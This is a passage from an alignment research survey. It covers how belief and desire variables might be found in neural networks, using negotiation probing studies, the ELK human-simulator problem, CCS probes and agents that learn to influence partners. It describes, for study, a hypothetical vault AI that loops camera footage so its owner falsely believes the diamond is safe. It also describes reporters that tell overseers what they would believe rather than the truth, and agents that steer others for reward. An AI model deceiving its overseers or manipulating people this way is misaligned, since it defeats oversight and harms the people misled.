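Doering and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by giving a network the right answers during training. In their simulation, pedestrians walk among 24 places in six categories, such as food and classes. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a belief about which places are open. Every place is open, so any belief that one is closed is false. Pedestrians pick a category, choose a place in it that they believe is open, and take a nearly shortest route there.

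The network has separate outputs for desires and beliefs, and the researchers trained both on the true values from the simulator. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two outputs and a summary of the current walk, so researchers can alter either output and see how the prediction changes.

To infer false beliefs, the network compares a pedestrian's general habits with their five most recent walks. If someone who usually goes to a café stops going, the network can infer that they think it has closed. This works in the simulation because preferences there never change, but a real person might have tired of the café. Designers worried about a system changing people's desires shouldn't build in the assumption that desires are fixed, because the network could then record a changed desire as a changed belief, which the objective wouldn't protect.

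Changing the desire output affected the network's predictions much more than changing the belief output. When the researchers replaced the inferred desire halfway through a walk with one that put all its weight on another category, the predicted probability of that category rose by about 34 percentage points. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed in the belief output lowered that destination's predicted probability by only 1.5 points for pedestrians from the training set and 2.4 points for new ones. For the training-set pedestrians, the effect was only borderline significant once the researchers grouped the results by pedestrian. A version of the network without the belief output predicted destinations almost as well, to within one percentage point.

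They also tested the edits by giving the simulated pedestrian the same changed belief or desire and recording where it chose to go. In a version of the simulation with more false beliefs, the network's top prediction matched that choice 18 to 22 per cent of the time after desire edits, compared with 6 to 8 per cent after belief edits. Even with correct labels and a purpose-built architecture, beliefs were much harder than desires to recover and use.

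When the researchers edited a desire, the belief stayed the same because they held it fixed. The experiment shows that people can build a network with separate controls for the two, but it can't show whether an ordinary language model keeps them separate. Doering and colleagues also don't claim that beliefs and desires can be identified from behaviour alone.

### Campers bargaining over firewood

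For language models, most of the evidence comes from negotiations. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from conversations in which two people play neighbours at a campsite and divide up packages of food, water and firewood. It uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 belief-desire-intention model, in which people form plans from what they believe and want. A negotiator's desire is her own ranking of the three items, her belief is what she thinks the other person's ranking is, and her intention is what she means to do with a particular remark, such as build rapport or describe a need.

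In this benchmark, "belief" refers only to what a negotiator thinks the other one wants. In the labelled dialogue that Chan and colleagues print, each negotiator's belief matches the other's desire in every round. A model that can work out both negotiators' rankings could therefore answer the belief questions by swapping the names. To test whether it represents beliefs separately from desires, researchers would need negotiators who misread each other, just as false-belief stories need a character who misses something.

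The desire labels aren't quite desires either, because they record a reader's current estimate of what the negotiator wants. The organisers assigned each participant a ranking before the conversation began, but the labels are based on what the dialogue has revealed so far. In the printed example, the label for one negotiator's top item changes from food to firewood between rounds.

Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, looked for these states inside Llama 3 models. They first tried to recover the participants' rankings from the original camping conversations. Three items have six possible orders, so random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. Linear probes on the activations for the last piece of text were right between 10 and 28 per cent of the time. LatentQA, which uses a language model as its decoder, got 62 per cent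 for one participant and 70 per cent for the other in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model. The decoder read the activations for the whole dialogue, so some of its advantage may come from having more text.

They then compared LatentQA on NegotiationToM with two methods that read the dialogue itself. The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model. The scores for desire, for belief, and for desire, belief and intention together count exact matches. The score for intention alone is micro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses.

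| Method | Desire | Belief | Intention | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA on activations | 38.4 | 38.1 | 66.0 | 15.2 |
| Model fine-tuned on dialogues | 50.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 17.7 |
| Model prompted to reason step by step | 35.9 | 17.6 | 40.5 | 5.5 |

People get all three right 43.8 per cent of the time, so the task is hard even for them. The fine-tuned model recovered both desires and beliefs better from the words than LatentQA did from the activations, so by Garg's standard this comparison gives no sign that the activations offer more than the wording. Each trained method's desire and belief scores are within a point of each other, as we would expect if the labels largely mirror each other. The model that reasoned step by step did much worse on beliefs, perhaps because questions about what one person thinks another wants are harder to parse.

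### Editing one state at a time

Jafari and colleagues also steered the models by adjusting their activations to change a belief, a desire or an intention, then had them continue the negotiation. Three stronger language models judged whether the edited or the unedited model's reply was closer to what the human said next. The edited version won 63 per cent of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 67 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter one.

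The model was playing one of the negotiators, so the "desire" edit set what the model's own character wanted. The "belief" edit set what that character thought its partner wanted, so only this edit changed a preference variable (the model's estimate of what its partner wants). Neither edit changed the model's estimate of what its partner believed.

Jafari and colleagues didn't check whether the other states stayed the same. In one of their examples, they edited the model to represent its partner as wanting firewood. The model replied that both of them needed firewood and proposed that each take two packages, although there were only three. The edit may also have changed what the model's own character wanted, or the model may have taken that need from the conversation. A win rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

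Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, start from a case in which a model correctly identifies that its partner wants firewood but then offers water. To find where models hold such information, they copied activations from one layer of a model into a second copy of it and prompted that copy with questions about the negotiators' states. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy identified the first negotiator's desire about 40 per cent of the time using activations from layers 2 to 4, compared with 8 per cent at layer 15 and 2 per cent at layer 24. Li, Shi and Deng conclude that models encode mental states mainly in early layers, and their layer-by-layer linear probes show a similar pattern.

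A less interesting explanation is that the second copy may be reading the dialogue and working out the answer itself, because activations in the first few layers still closely resemble the input words. With activations from layer 0, it scored 37 per cent, close to the model's 40 per cent when it read the dialogue normally. Jafari and colleagues recovered 38 per cent of desires on the same benchmark from layer 15 of a similar model, but they used a decoder trained to read that layer. The middle layers apparently still contain the information, but in a form that an untrained copy can't use.

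Li, Shi and Deng next trained small additions to the early layers so that the second copy would correctly answer questions about beliefs, desires and intentions. For the first negotiator's desire, accuracy at layer 24 rose from 2 to 51 per cent. When they used the improved activations to generate negotiation replies, human judges' ratings of the replies' reasoning about mental states rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rubric gave full marks for accurate statements in explicit language, such as "You believe that...", and zero to replies with no psychological phrasing, so part of the gain may come from the replies' wording.

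This training pushes the model towards the correct labels. It doesn't set a desire to a new value while holding the belief fixed, so the *CoSToM* results can't show whether the two are separable. The network by Doering and colleagues is built to keep beliefs and desires separate, and Jafari and colleagues never measured the states they weren't editing. None of these studies tests whether editing a desire inside a language model leaves the corresponding belief unchanged. Holmov and colleagues found spillover when they edited other user attributes, so the belief might change too.

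A fair test shouldn't count every change in the belief as a fault. Suppose researchers edit a model's estimate of Mei's desires so that she wants risk instead of safety, and then ask the model what she thinks of the asset. If the conversation shows only that she bought it, the model should change its answer, since a buyer who wants risk probably thinks the asset is risky. Given the purchase, each estimate depends on the other, even in a model that represents them separately.

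Researchers could avoid this by using conversations that establish the user's belief independently of her desire, for instance by having Mei say she has read that the asset never loses money. Editing the desire variable should then change the advice but not the model's answer about what she believes. Researchers would also need to run the reverse test, editing the belief variable and checking that the model's answer about what she wants stays the same, and to include users with unusual combinations of beliefs and desires.

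### Wants that depend on beliefs

Even a perfect editing method would leave designers with a problem, because many desires are instrumental, meaning that people want one thing as a means to another. One camper in the negotiation data wants extra water because of a drought, and isn't sure whether the nearby stream has dried up. Her final desire, the thing she wants for its own sake, is presumably not to go thirsty. Another camper tries to remove a partner's desire by changing a belief, saying, "You're close to the forest, you won't need firewood."

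Suppose the camper values a package of water at the probability she gives to the stream being dry, times how bad going thirsty would be for her. If the probability is 0.8 and she rates going thirsty as 10, water is worth 8 to her, more than firewood at 5. An assistant then tells her, correctly, that the stream is running. Her probability falls to 0.1, so water is now worth 1 and she ranks firewood first. Her ranking has reversed, but she minds going thirsty as much as before.

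NegotiationToM would count this as a change of desire, because it defines desire as the ranking. Her preferences could reasonably mean either the ranking or how much she minds being thirsty. If designers protected the ranking, their assistant would get no credit for any benefit that came from changing it, even by giving her accurate news about the stream. The assistant could get credit for the news if they protected only how much she minds being thirsty.

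Some definitions of desire make the problem worse. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), which describes an agent designed to persuade people, defines desire as whether someone is unwilling, hesitant or willing to do what the agent is arguing for. In Mei's case, that would be how keen she is to buy, which is what an argument is meant to change. This willingness is also close to an intention. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that learn some of these components, finds that they often represent intentions and desires together, usually in a form that is hard to inspect.

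Whether a desire is instrumental or final also affects what a successful edit should change. If researchers edit a model's estimate of what the camper ultimately wants, its estimate of what she believes about the stream should stay the same, but if they edit its estimate of that belief, its estimate of how much she wants water should change too. Otherwise, the model would be treating her desire for water as fixed, and its advice would go wrong as soon as the facts changed.

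Designers might therefore protect only final desires and let the assistant change everything else by giving evidence, but they would face the same ambiguity as in Mei's purchase. The camper might value water at 8 because she sees a 0.8 chance of needing it and a loss of 10 if she doesn't have it, or a 0.4 chance and a loss of 20. To tell these apart, someone has to find out what she believes, or tell her something new and see how her ranking changes.

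Final desires can also be too general to be worth protecting. If all Mei ultimately wants is to enjoy life, getting her to love gambling would count as showing her a new way to do that, and the objective would permit the influence its designers meant to discourage. Protecting more specific desires would rule this out, but it would also block honest information more often. An instrumental desire can also become a final one. Someone who takes up running for her health may come to love it, and keep running even after learning that it did her health no good.

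One workable rule would be to treat a desire as instrumental if the person would drop it on learning that the belief behind it was false, and to protect all other desires. This would handle the camper's water fairly well. The rule's implications are less clear if the assistant suggests that Mei trade with play money for a week. She would learn how winning and losing feel, which is evidence about whether she would enjoy trading, but she might also develop a new taste for it. The designers would have to decide which of these effects the objective should count.

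## The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge

A model of what people believe can also arise as a by-product of training an AI system to answer questions using answers that people supply. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center describe how this could happen. They wanted a way to make a system report facts that it had worked out but its overseers couldn't see, and worried that training would instead produce a system that reports whatever the overseers would believe. They wanted to avoid this outcome, but a path-specific objective that protects a person's beliefs needs a model of those beliefs.

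### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. A camera films the vault, and an AI system operates its many mechanisms because the owner can't operate them well. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system tries out many sequences in the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

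Some sequences lead to a good video even though the diamond is missing. They might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the room in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap somehow, but the owner can't see it. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The designers train the reporter on people's answers about situations they fully understand, and hope that it will also answer correctly about situations they don't.

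Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the owner's concepts. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space and the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag", the direct translator checks which points contain the diamond. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. The table shows their answers about the diamond and the camera, assuming nobody could detect the tampering from the video.

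| Diamond | Camera | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Intact | Diamond | Present, intact | Present, intact |
| Stolen | Intact | Empty pedestal | Stolen, intact | Stolen, intact |
| Present | Tampered with | Diamond | Present, tampered with | Present, intact |
| Stolen | Tampered with | Diamond | Stolen, tampered with | Present, intact |

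The human simulator gives the same answers in three rows because the video is the same in all three. The training data would cover the two rows with an intact camera, and perhaps some clumsy tampering that people notice. Both reporters would describe these cases correctly. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then nobody can supply a correct label. If training has produced the human simulator, a plan that includes such tampering gets reassuring answers as well as a good video, which makes the system more likely to choose it.

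### Why training may favour the human simulator

The human simulator predicts people's answers, and the labels are people's answers. Suppose the designers collect a million labels, and in 100 of them a person says that the diamond is safe when it isn't. The human simulator reproduces these errors, while the direct translator gives the true answer and is penalized each time. Christiano and colleagues think that designers could deal with such errors, for example by finding the few labels with an unusually large effect on the reporter and rechecking them. But even with perfect labels the two reporters score equally well, so the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily.

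The human simulator could be the simpler reporter, because it needs only a model of how people reason, which is complicated but has a fixed size. The direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's variables to people's concepts, and that dictionary may grow with the predictor. The 2021 report illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator has to store the whole cell pattern for each object. If the objects are large enough, these patterns take up more space than the rules by which people expect objects to behave, so a penalty on complicated reporters would favour the human simulator.

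The human simulator may also be able to reuse the predictor's model of people, since the predictor needs a good model of human behaviour if people appear in its data. Christiano and his co-authors treat this as a secondary worry because a reporter could learn to simulate people from scratch anyway.

Better labels would rule out only some human simulators. The designers could ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer would give wrong answers in training. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100 would answer correctly in training, but would fail later if the system found an attack based on physics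 that no person understands.

Another approach is to add a regulariser, a term in the training loss that favours one kind of reporter over another even when both answer the training questions equally well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families among 197 proposals submitted to a competition. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary. For example, two worlds can produce the same video even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has taken it and faked the video. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, while the direct translator's answers differ, so rewarding variety should favour the direct translator.

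The Center's counterexample is a human simulator that answers partly at random. Suppose a person watching the video would give a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is there. The reporter calculates this figure, then uses arbitrary details of the predictor's internal state like a die roll to choose between "present" and "stolen". Its answers vary between worlds with the same video, but that variation has nothing to do with where the diamond is. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, it still takes less with the random choice added.

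These arguments show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Anyone who wants to use a human simulator as a belief variable can't rely on these arguments, because they would need training to produce one dependably. The Alignment Research Center thinks some training methods would probably produce a mixture, which translates some of the predictor's knowledge directly and simulates a person for the rest. As a model of the owner's beliefs, a mixture would sometimes credit her with facts that only the predictor had worked out.

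### Protecting what the simulator computes

The human simulator turns observations into beliefs. Its advantage over the retrieval mechanisms that researchers have found in stories is that designers can apply it to a video that nobody has watched. They could use the predictor to generate the video that the owner would have seen after some default action, then pass it to the human simulator to get the belief she would have held. That belief wouldn't depend on the action under evaluation, so it could serve as the baseline value in a path-specific objective.

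Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the system has time either to guard the diamond or to loop old camera footage, but not both. Guarding works half the time. Looping lets the thief take the diamond but leaves the owner believing it is safe. The system earns 5 if an audit finds the diamond and 10 if the owner believes it is safe. Guarding earns 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 on average and looping earns 10, so an ordinary system loops the footage.

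Now the designers hold the owner's belief at what it would have been if the system had done nothing, in which case she would have watched the theft. Guarding earns 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average and looping earns nothing, so the system guards the diamond.

This works only because of the audit. In the original problem the reward comes entirely from people's judgement of the video, so every path from the action to the reward runs through someone's beliefs. If the designers held those beliefs fixed, guarding and looping would score the same, and the system would have no reason to guard anything. So the human simulator can't replace the direct translator. Designers would still need a measure of the diamond itself, and if the reward depended only on that measure, the system would gain nothing by tampering with the owner's beliefs. Protecting her beliefs is useful when the reward also depends on them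 for some good reason, for instance because she pays for the service only while she feels the diamond is safe.

### What a gap between the reporters would reveal

Designers who had both reporters could compare their answers. Where the answers disagree, the owner would believe something that the predictor represents as false, and the designers could reject any plan that leads to such a disagreement or ask for an explanation.

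A gap alone doesn't show that the system is deceiving anyone. The thief might have looped the camera himself, and then the owner would be wrong whatever the system did. To exclude such cases, the designers could check whether the gap also appears under the default action. Even a gap that the system causes might be accidental. If the system switches off the lights to save power and the camera then misses a theft, the owner's mistake doesn't increase the system's reward. To test whether the false belief is a means to more reward, the designers could hold the belief fixed and see whether the plan loses value. If it does, the system has an instrumental control incentive. In the example above, the value of looping the camera drops from 10 to 0.

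All this requires the direct translator, which nobody knows how to obtain reliably. With a single reporter of unknown type, designers could look for behaviour that only a human simulator would produce. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping a thief. A harmless-looking pattern of memory access gives a 49 per cent chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond appears safe, but people who notice the pattern don't know what it does. When it occurs, the diamond appears safe about half the time, and people consider tampering and a successful defence about equally likely explanations.

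A human simulator therefore gives tampering and a successful defence an average probability of about 25 per cent each. It reports both together only 0.5 per cent of the time, although unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator gives 49 per cent for tampering and 1 per cent for a successful defence, and treats the two as unrelated. If a reporter's answers strongly tended to exclude each other, that would suggest it is a human simulator. But a more elaborate reporter might adjust its answers to pass this check, and the 2021 report doesn't rule that out.

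Researchers who look inside the network might assume that the predictor computes what is true before it computes what people will believe, so that a variable it computes early must be about the world. The 2021 report gives a counterexample in which a thief first fakes the video, then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out. Once the video is faked, the predictor can determine that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft itself is still uncertain.

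Designers might also fail to recognise a human simulator. Some prize proposals would penalise a reporter if another network could use its activations to predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replies that a scrambled human simulator could give the same answers without being useful for anything else. I expect this to matter mainly if designers train against human simulators, since otherwise nothing rewards the scrambling. Designers who want to find a human simulator should avoid such penalties.

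### Probes that found Alice's opinion

Language models offer a way to test whether a probe reads the truth or somebody's opinion of it. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, tried to find what a model knows without any labels. Burns and colleagues, who introduced it, turned each question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer yes and x⁻ with the answer no, and trained a probe p to give each text a probability of being true. For each pair the loss is:

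(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Burns and colleagues expected that few things in a model besides its knowledge would meet both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency and confidence conditions of contrast-consistent search. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, assigned arbitrarily. A probe that gives h for x⁺ (the question answered "yes") and 1 − h for x⁻ (the same question answered "no") makes both terms of the loss zero. Logical consistency therefore can't show whose beliefs a probe has found. For example, h could be the opinion of some character, since a person who thinks that a review is positive doesn't also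 think that it is negative.

They then tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews. They added a sentence to each prompt saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The prompt also called Alice an expert whose answers everyone copies, which may have made her opinion more prominent. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, they had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

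This failure is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a belief variable, because the opinion of a character, Alice, was the easiest thing to find in the activations. But her opinion was also written in the prompt, so a program that searched for "positive" after "Alice thinks it is" would have done as well. In the same experiments, the methods also learned to tell whether a prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed", which has nothing to do with anyone's beliefs.

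A third experiment described Alice's views only in general terms and asked for the topic of a text. For texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes learned her opinion, and the probes differed only in their random starting values. This is better evidence because the prompt never stated her answer. But the activations also separated texts about companies from other texts more sharply under this prompt, so some probes may have tracked the topic instead of her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

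The truth and a simulated person's beliefs are easier to separate when researchers have labels for both. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' activations even when their outputs were wrong. So a network can represent the correct answer while outputting what an unreliable persona would say. Because the researchers also know the persona's answers, such a study is a good place to look for the persona's beliefs as well as the truth. However, a persona made by fine-tuning is much simpler than a user, who makes different mistakes on different subjects.

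More recent work mostly looks for hidden knowledge rather than the beliefs of a mistaken observer. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model, instead of a separate decoder, to reveal what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models in its tests and scores a method by whether the answer it extracts matches the truth, so a method that perfectly recovered the quirky persona's belief would score badly.

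Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, yet they could recover it by questioning the model and by examining its activations. This shows that interpretability can find information that nobody wrote down. Finding a belief variable would also require this, although a secret word isn't a belief about the world.

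### Sending the AI's reasoning through a model of a person

Designers could build in a model of a person instead of searching for one. *ELK Proposal*, a response to the 2021 report, assumes a perfect simulation of the person who labels the training data, and freezes it so that training can't change it. The predictor runs for part of its time, and an encoder writes the predictor's intermediate results into the simulated person's state of mind. The simulated person thinks for a while, and a decoder passes the results back to the predictor, which finishes its prediction. To answer a question, the encoder writes the predictor's final state into the simulated person, and the reporter reads the answer from the simulated person's state of mind.

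The hope is that the simulated person will think most usefully when the encoder informs them honestly, so that training for accurate predictions also rewards honest translation. The post includes a counterexample from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in which the encoder calculates what several imaginary extra cameras would show and gives the simulated person that footage. This would be about as useful in training as honest translation, but it would fail whenever the thief's trick would also fool the imaginary cameras.

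The Alignment Research Center gives a stranger counterexample to a similar proposal. The predictor might tell the simulated person about a world where the output of a computer in the corner determines what happens next. The person would then spend their time doing a calculation that the predictor needed, and their beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the vault. The *ELK Proposal* estimates a 90 per cent chance that no simple design escapes every counterexample.

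This design is attractive for locating a belief variable because the designers put the variable there themselves. But even if the encoder works as intended, the simulated person believes what someone would believe after a full briefing from the AI, which the real owner hasn't had. To model the owner's actual beliefs, the designers would have to leave out the encoder and give the simulated person only what the owner has seen. They would then be building a human simulator directly instead of relying on training to produce one. Simulating a person accurately is the difficult part, and it is taken for granted in the proposal.

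### From a labeller's beliefs to a user's preferences

A human simulator trained on labels models the people who supplied them. Those people saw the whole video and the list of actions, while someone using an assistant sees a chat window. The Alignment Research Center treats the human simulator as a model of people with the best available AI assistance, who would know far more than most users. Suppose Mei misunderstands the risk of a volatile asset and asks an assistant about it. A simulator of well-informed labellers would represent her as understanding the risk. An objective that used this as her baseline belief would score each message as though she had never been mistaken.

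The designers could try to make the human simulator simulate individual people by marking each label with the labeller who gave it. The Center considers a similar scheme that numbers each label by how carefully it was judged. It warns that the reporter would probably learn how the labels with each number were produced, and behave badly when given a number that the training process could never have produced. A new user might cause the same problem, although users resemble past labellers much more closely than a perfect judge does.

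An AI system that isn't trained on human answers may not contain a model of human beliefs and preferences. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts society using principles that don't refer to what any individual believes or prefers. This seems less likely for a language model, because people constantly explain their beliefs in the text it learns from, but it is a real possibility for a recommender or an agent trained on sensor readings.

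The human simulator also gives no direct information about preferences. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show how a model of someone's beliefs could help infer what that person values. Their first example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and people watching the video thought it had succeeded and gave it good ratings. If the designers knew that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they could conclude that she values grasping, and reward grasping from then on.

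In their theory, a person cares about a set of features, and R(ω) is how much she likes feature ω. When she makes an observation o, such as watching a video, she believes each feature to be present to some degree, ε(o, ω). Her feedback is the sum over all features:

feedback(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

The designers can solve for R using the owner's feedback and a model of her beliefs. Suppose she values a safe diamond at 8 and an undamaged room at 2. If every video leads her to believe either that both are fine or that neither is, her feedback is always 10 or 0, and the designers can't tell how much of the 10 comes from each. If they also show her a video that leads her to believe the diamond is safe but the room is damaged, her feedback is 8, and they can infer both values. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, this ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about the available observations cover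 all the combinations of features that can occur.

This result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, because Lang and Forré assume that the designers know everything about how the person's feedback arises except R. A human simulator might supply part of that knowledge if it models the person's beliefs accurately and designers can express those beliefs as features. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. They also prove that the belief model needn't match the person's beliefs exactly, provided it can represent whatever the true model could. Their work is theoretical, so it can't show whether existing models meet these conditions.

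Even a perfect R describes only what the person values now, and a system might change that. The 2021 report excludes such cases from the problem it tries to solve. In one example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. A direct translator could correctly report that the person is alive and well and that nobody has tampered with the cameras. The human simulator would report the same, so comparing their answers would not reveal the change in the person's values.

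Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at the other advertisements the person could have watched. If nearly all of them would have left the person indifferent to paperclips, the designers can discount the one future in which the person cares about paperclips. This resembles a policy baseline, with a typical advertisement as the default. For a related problem, in which the AI makes people easier to please, Christiano and colleagues propose that people in one possible future judge a different one. Making the people in a future easier to please would then not raise that future's rating, so the AI would gain nothing by changing the preferences of the people its plan affects, as with a path-specific objective. The AI would predict the judges' verdicts, so the designers would not have to find the judges' preferences inside a network.

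## Models of people in reinforcement-learning agents

Unlike a language model, a reinforcement-learning agent usually observes only what others do, and it may contain no model of them. If it does contain one, the model may have emerged while the agent was learning something else. The designers may also have included a component for the model, and either let training determine what it represents or specified that in advance.

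### A cook that learned how fast its partner was

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studies agents trained on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup in a small kitchen. One job is to put ingredients in the pot and the other is to serve the soup. The simulated partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions at each job, so a partner might be quick at filling the pot but slow at serving. The agent couldn't observe these speeds directly, but it could choose which job its partner worked on.

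The agent was a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers, a memory it carried from one time step to the next. It earned reward for delivering soup and, early in training, some extra reward for steps such as adding an ingredient. Nothing in its design or reward required it to model its partner.

The researchers paired the trained agents with 46 partners in five kitchens, and trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at one job from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent worked alongside its partner, but how accurate depended on how the agent had been trained:

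- Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs.
- It was lower for agents that had trained with only one partner.
- It was lowest for agents that had trained with many partners but couldn't assign the jobs.

The agents that couldn't assign jobs had met the full range of partners and seen them do both jobs. Yet their hidden states revealed less about a partner's speed than the hidden states of agents that had met only one partner. Mon-Williams and his co-authors conclude that partner models emerge when an agent can influence what its partner does.

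The agent's best policy depended on its partner's speed, so it had a response incentive over speed. It had no instrumental control incentive over speed, because it could change its partner's job but not its partner's speed. The researchers also found that a faster agent had less incentive to respond to its partner's abilities and settled on a policy that ignored them. By the same reasoning, a recommender might learn a lot about its users' tastes if catering to them increases its reward, and very little if one popular feed works for everyone.

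The probes were compared with random numbers, which are an easy baseline to beat, and a simple count of the partner's actions might predict speed just as well. An agent that gives its partner the faster job may also store that decision, so a probe could be detecting the decision instead of an estimate of speed. The probes were also tested only on new episodes with the same 46 partners used to train them.

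The evidence that the agent uses the information is behavioural. The agent tended to give partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent changed the assignments and soup production recovered. A stronger test would be to copy the hidden state from an episode with a fast server into one with a slow server and check whether the assignment changes. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest transplanting hidden states in future work for a different purpose, to see whether agents can reuse what they learned about a partner.

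In another experiment, the agents could see only their own square of the kitchen. Those trained with varied partners still delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. These results measure performance, so they are weaker evidence of an internal model than the probe results. Speed is also an ability rather than a preference, and the partners all worked towards the same reward, so the study can't show whether a preference variable would emerge in the same way.

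### Learning how an opponent changes

Before this study, most researchers who wanted an agent to model others gave it a dedicated component for the purpose. An early example, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, also learns how the other party changes. They assume that two agents meet repeatedly, and that the other agent keeps one strategy throughout each meeting but may change it before the next. Their method has three parts:

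1. An encoder reads the agent's record of the last meeting (its states, actions and rewards) and outputs z, eight numbers that represent the other agent's next strategy.
2. A decoder combines z with the agent's current state s and action a to predict the next state s′ and the reward r. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximise log p(s′, r | s, a, z), so z has to contain whatever about the other agent helps with these predictions.
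3. The agent's policy receives z as an input.

The encoder also learns from the reinforcement-learning objective, but nobody labels z.

The test used two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker shot left, middle or right, always away from where the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker couldn't see where the striker was aiming. An agent without z learned to cover one side and blocked 44 per cent of the last 100 shots, while the agent with z blocked 91 per cent.

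The blocker also earned a bonus for blocking on the left. A short-sighted version of the agent, which maximised its reward in the current meeting, faced shots spread evenly across the three directions. The full version, which maximised its reward over many meetings, drew 41 per cent of shots to the left. The maximum possible was 50 per cent, because the striker never shot in the same direction twice in a row. The full version earned an average reward of 1.15 per meeting, against 1.0 for the short-sighted version.

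The agent received no explicit reward for influencing the striker. It had learned how each block would change the striker's next shot, so once later rewards counted, it could get more reward by steering the striker.

In a simpler simulation, an agent chased a hidden target around a circle. The target moved about 11 degrees one way if the agent finished inside the circle, and the same amount the other way if it finished outside. The short-sighted agent reached the target accurately each time. The far-sighted agent deliberately stopped short or overshot to keep the target near the agent's starting point, so that it had less distance to travel.

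Xie and colleagues present such influence as useful, and it can be. In their main example, an autonomous car builds trust with the driver behind it so that it can slow both cars safely before roadworks. But a recommender could use the same method to steer its users towards whatever moods or opinions make them click most.

The same encoder could also help designers prevent the agent from steering the striker. Given a record of a meeting in which the agent took a default action, the encoder predicts the strategy the striker would adopt in response. A policy baseline would substitute this strategy for the actual one, so designers could score each block as though the striker had been reacting to the default. The bonus would then no longer reward steering.

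The results don't show that the method can steer a person. The researchers found the far-sighted agent too brittle to play against people, because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when human shots were imperfect. They instead tested the short-sighted version against one expert, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the agent without z.

It is also unclear whether z is closer to a belief or a desire. The striker always wants to score, and the blocker affects only where the striker aims. In the driving example, trust is a belief about the car, but the strategy is whether to follow or to pass. Designers who protected z would face the same difficulty as with Mei's keenness to buy, because a change in either a belief or a desire can change a strategy.

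### Preferences inferred from clicks

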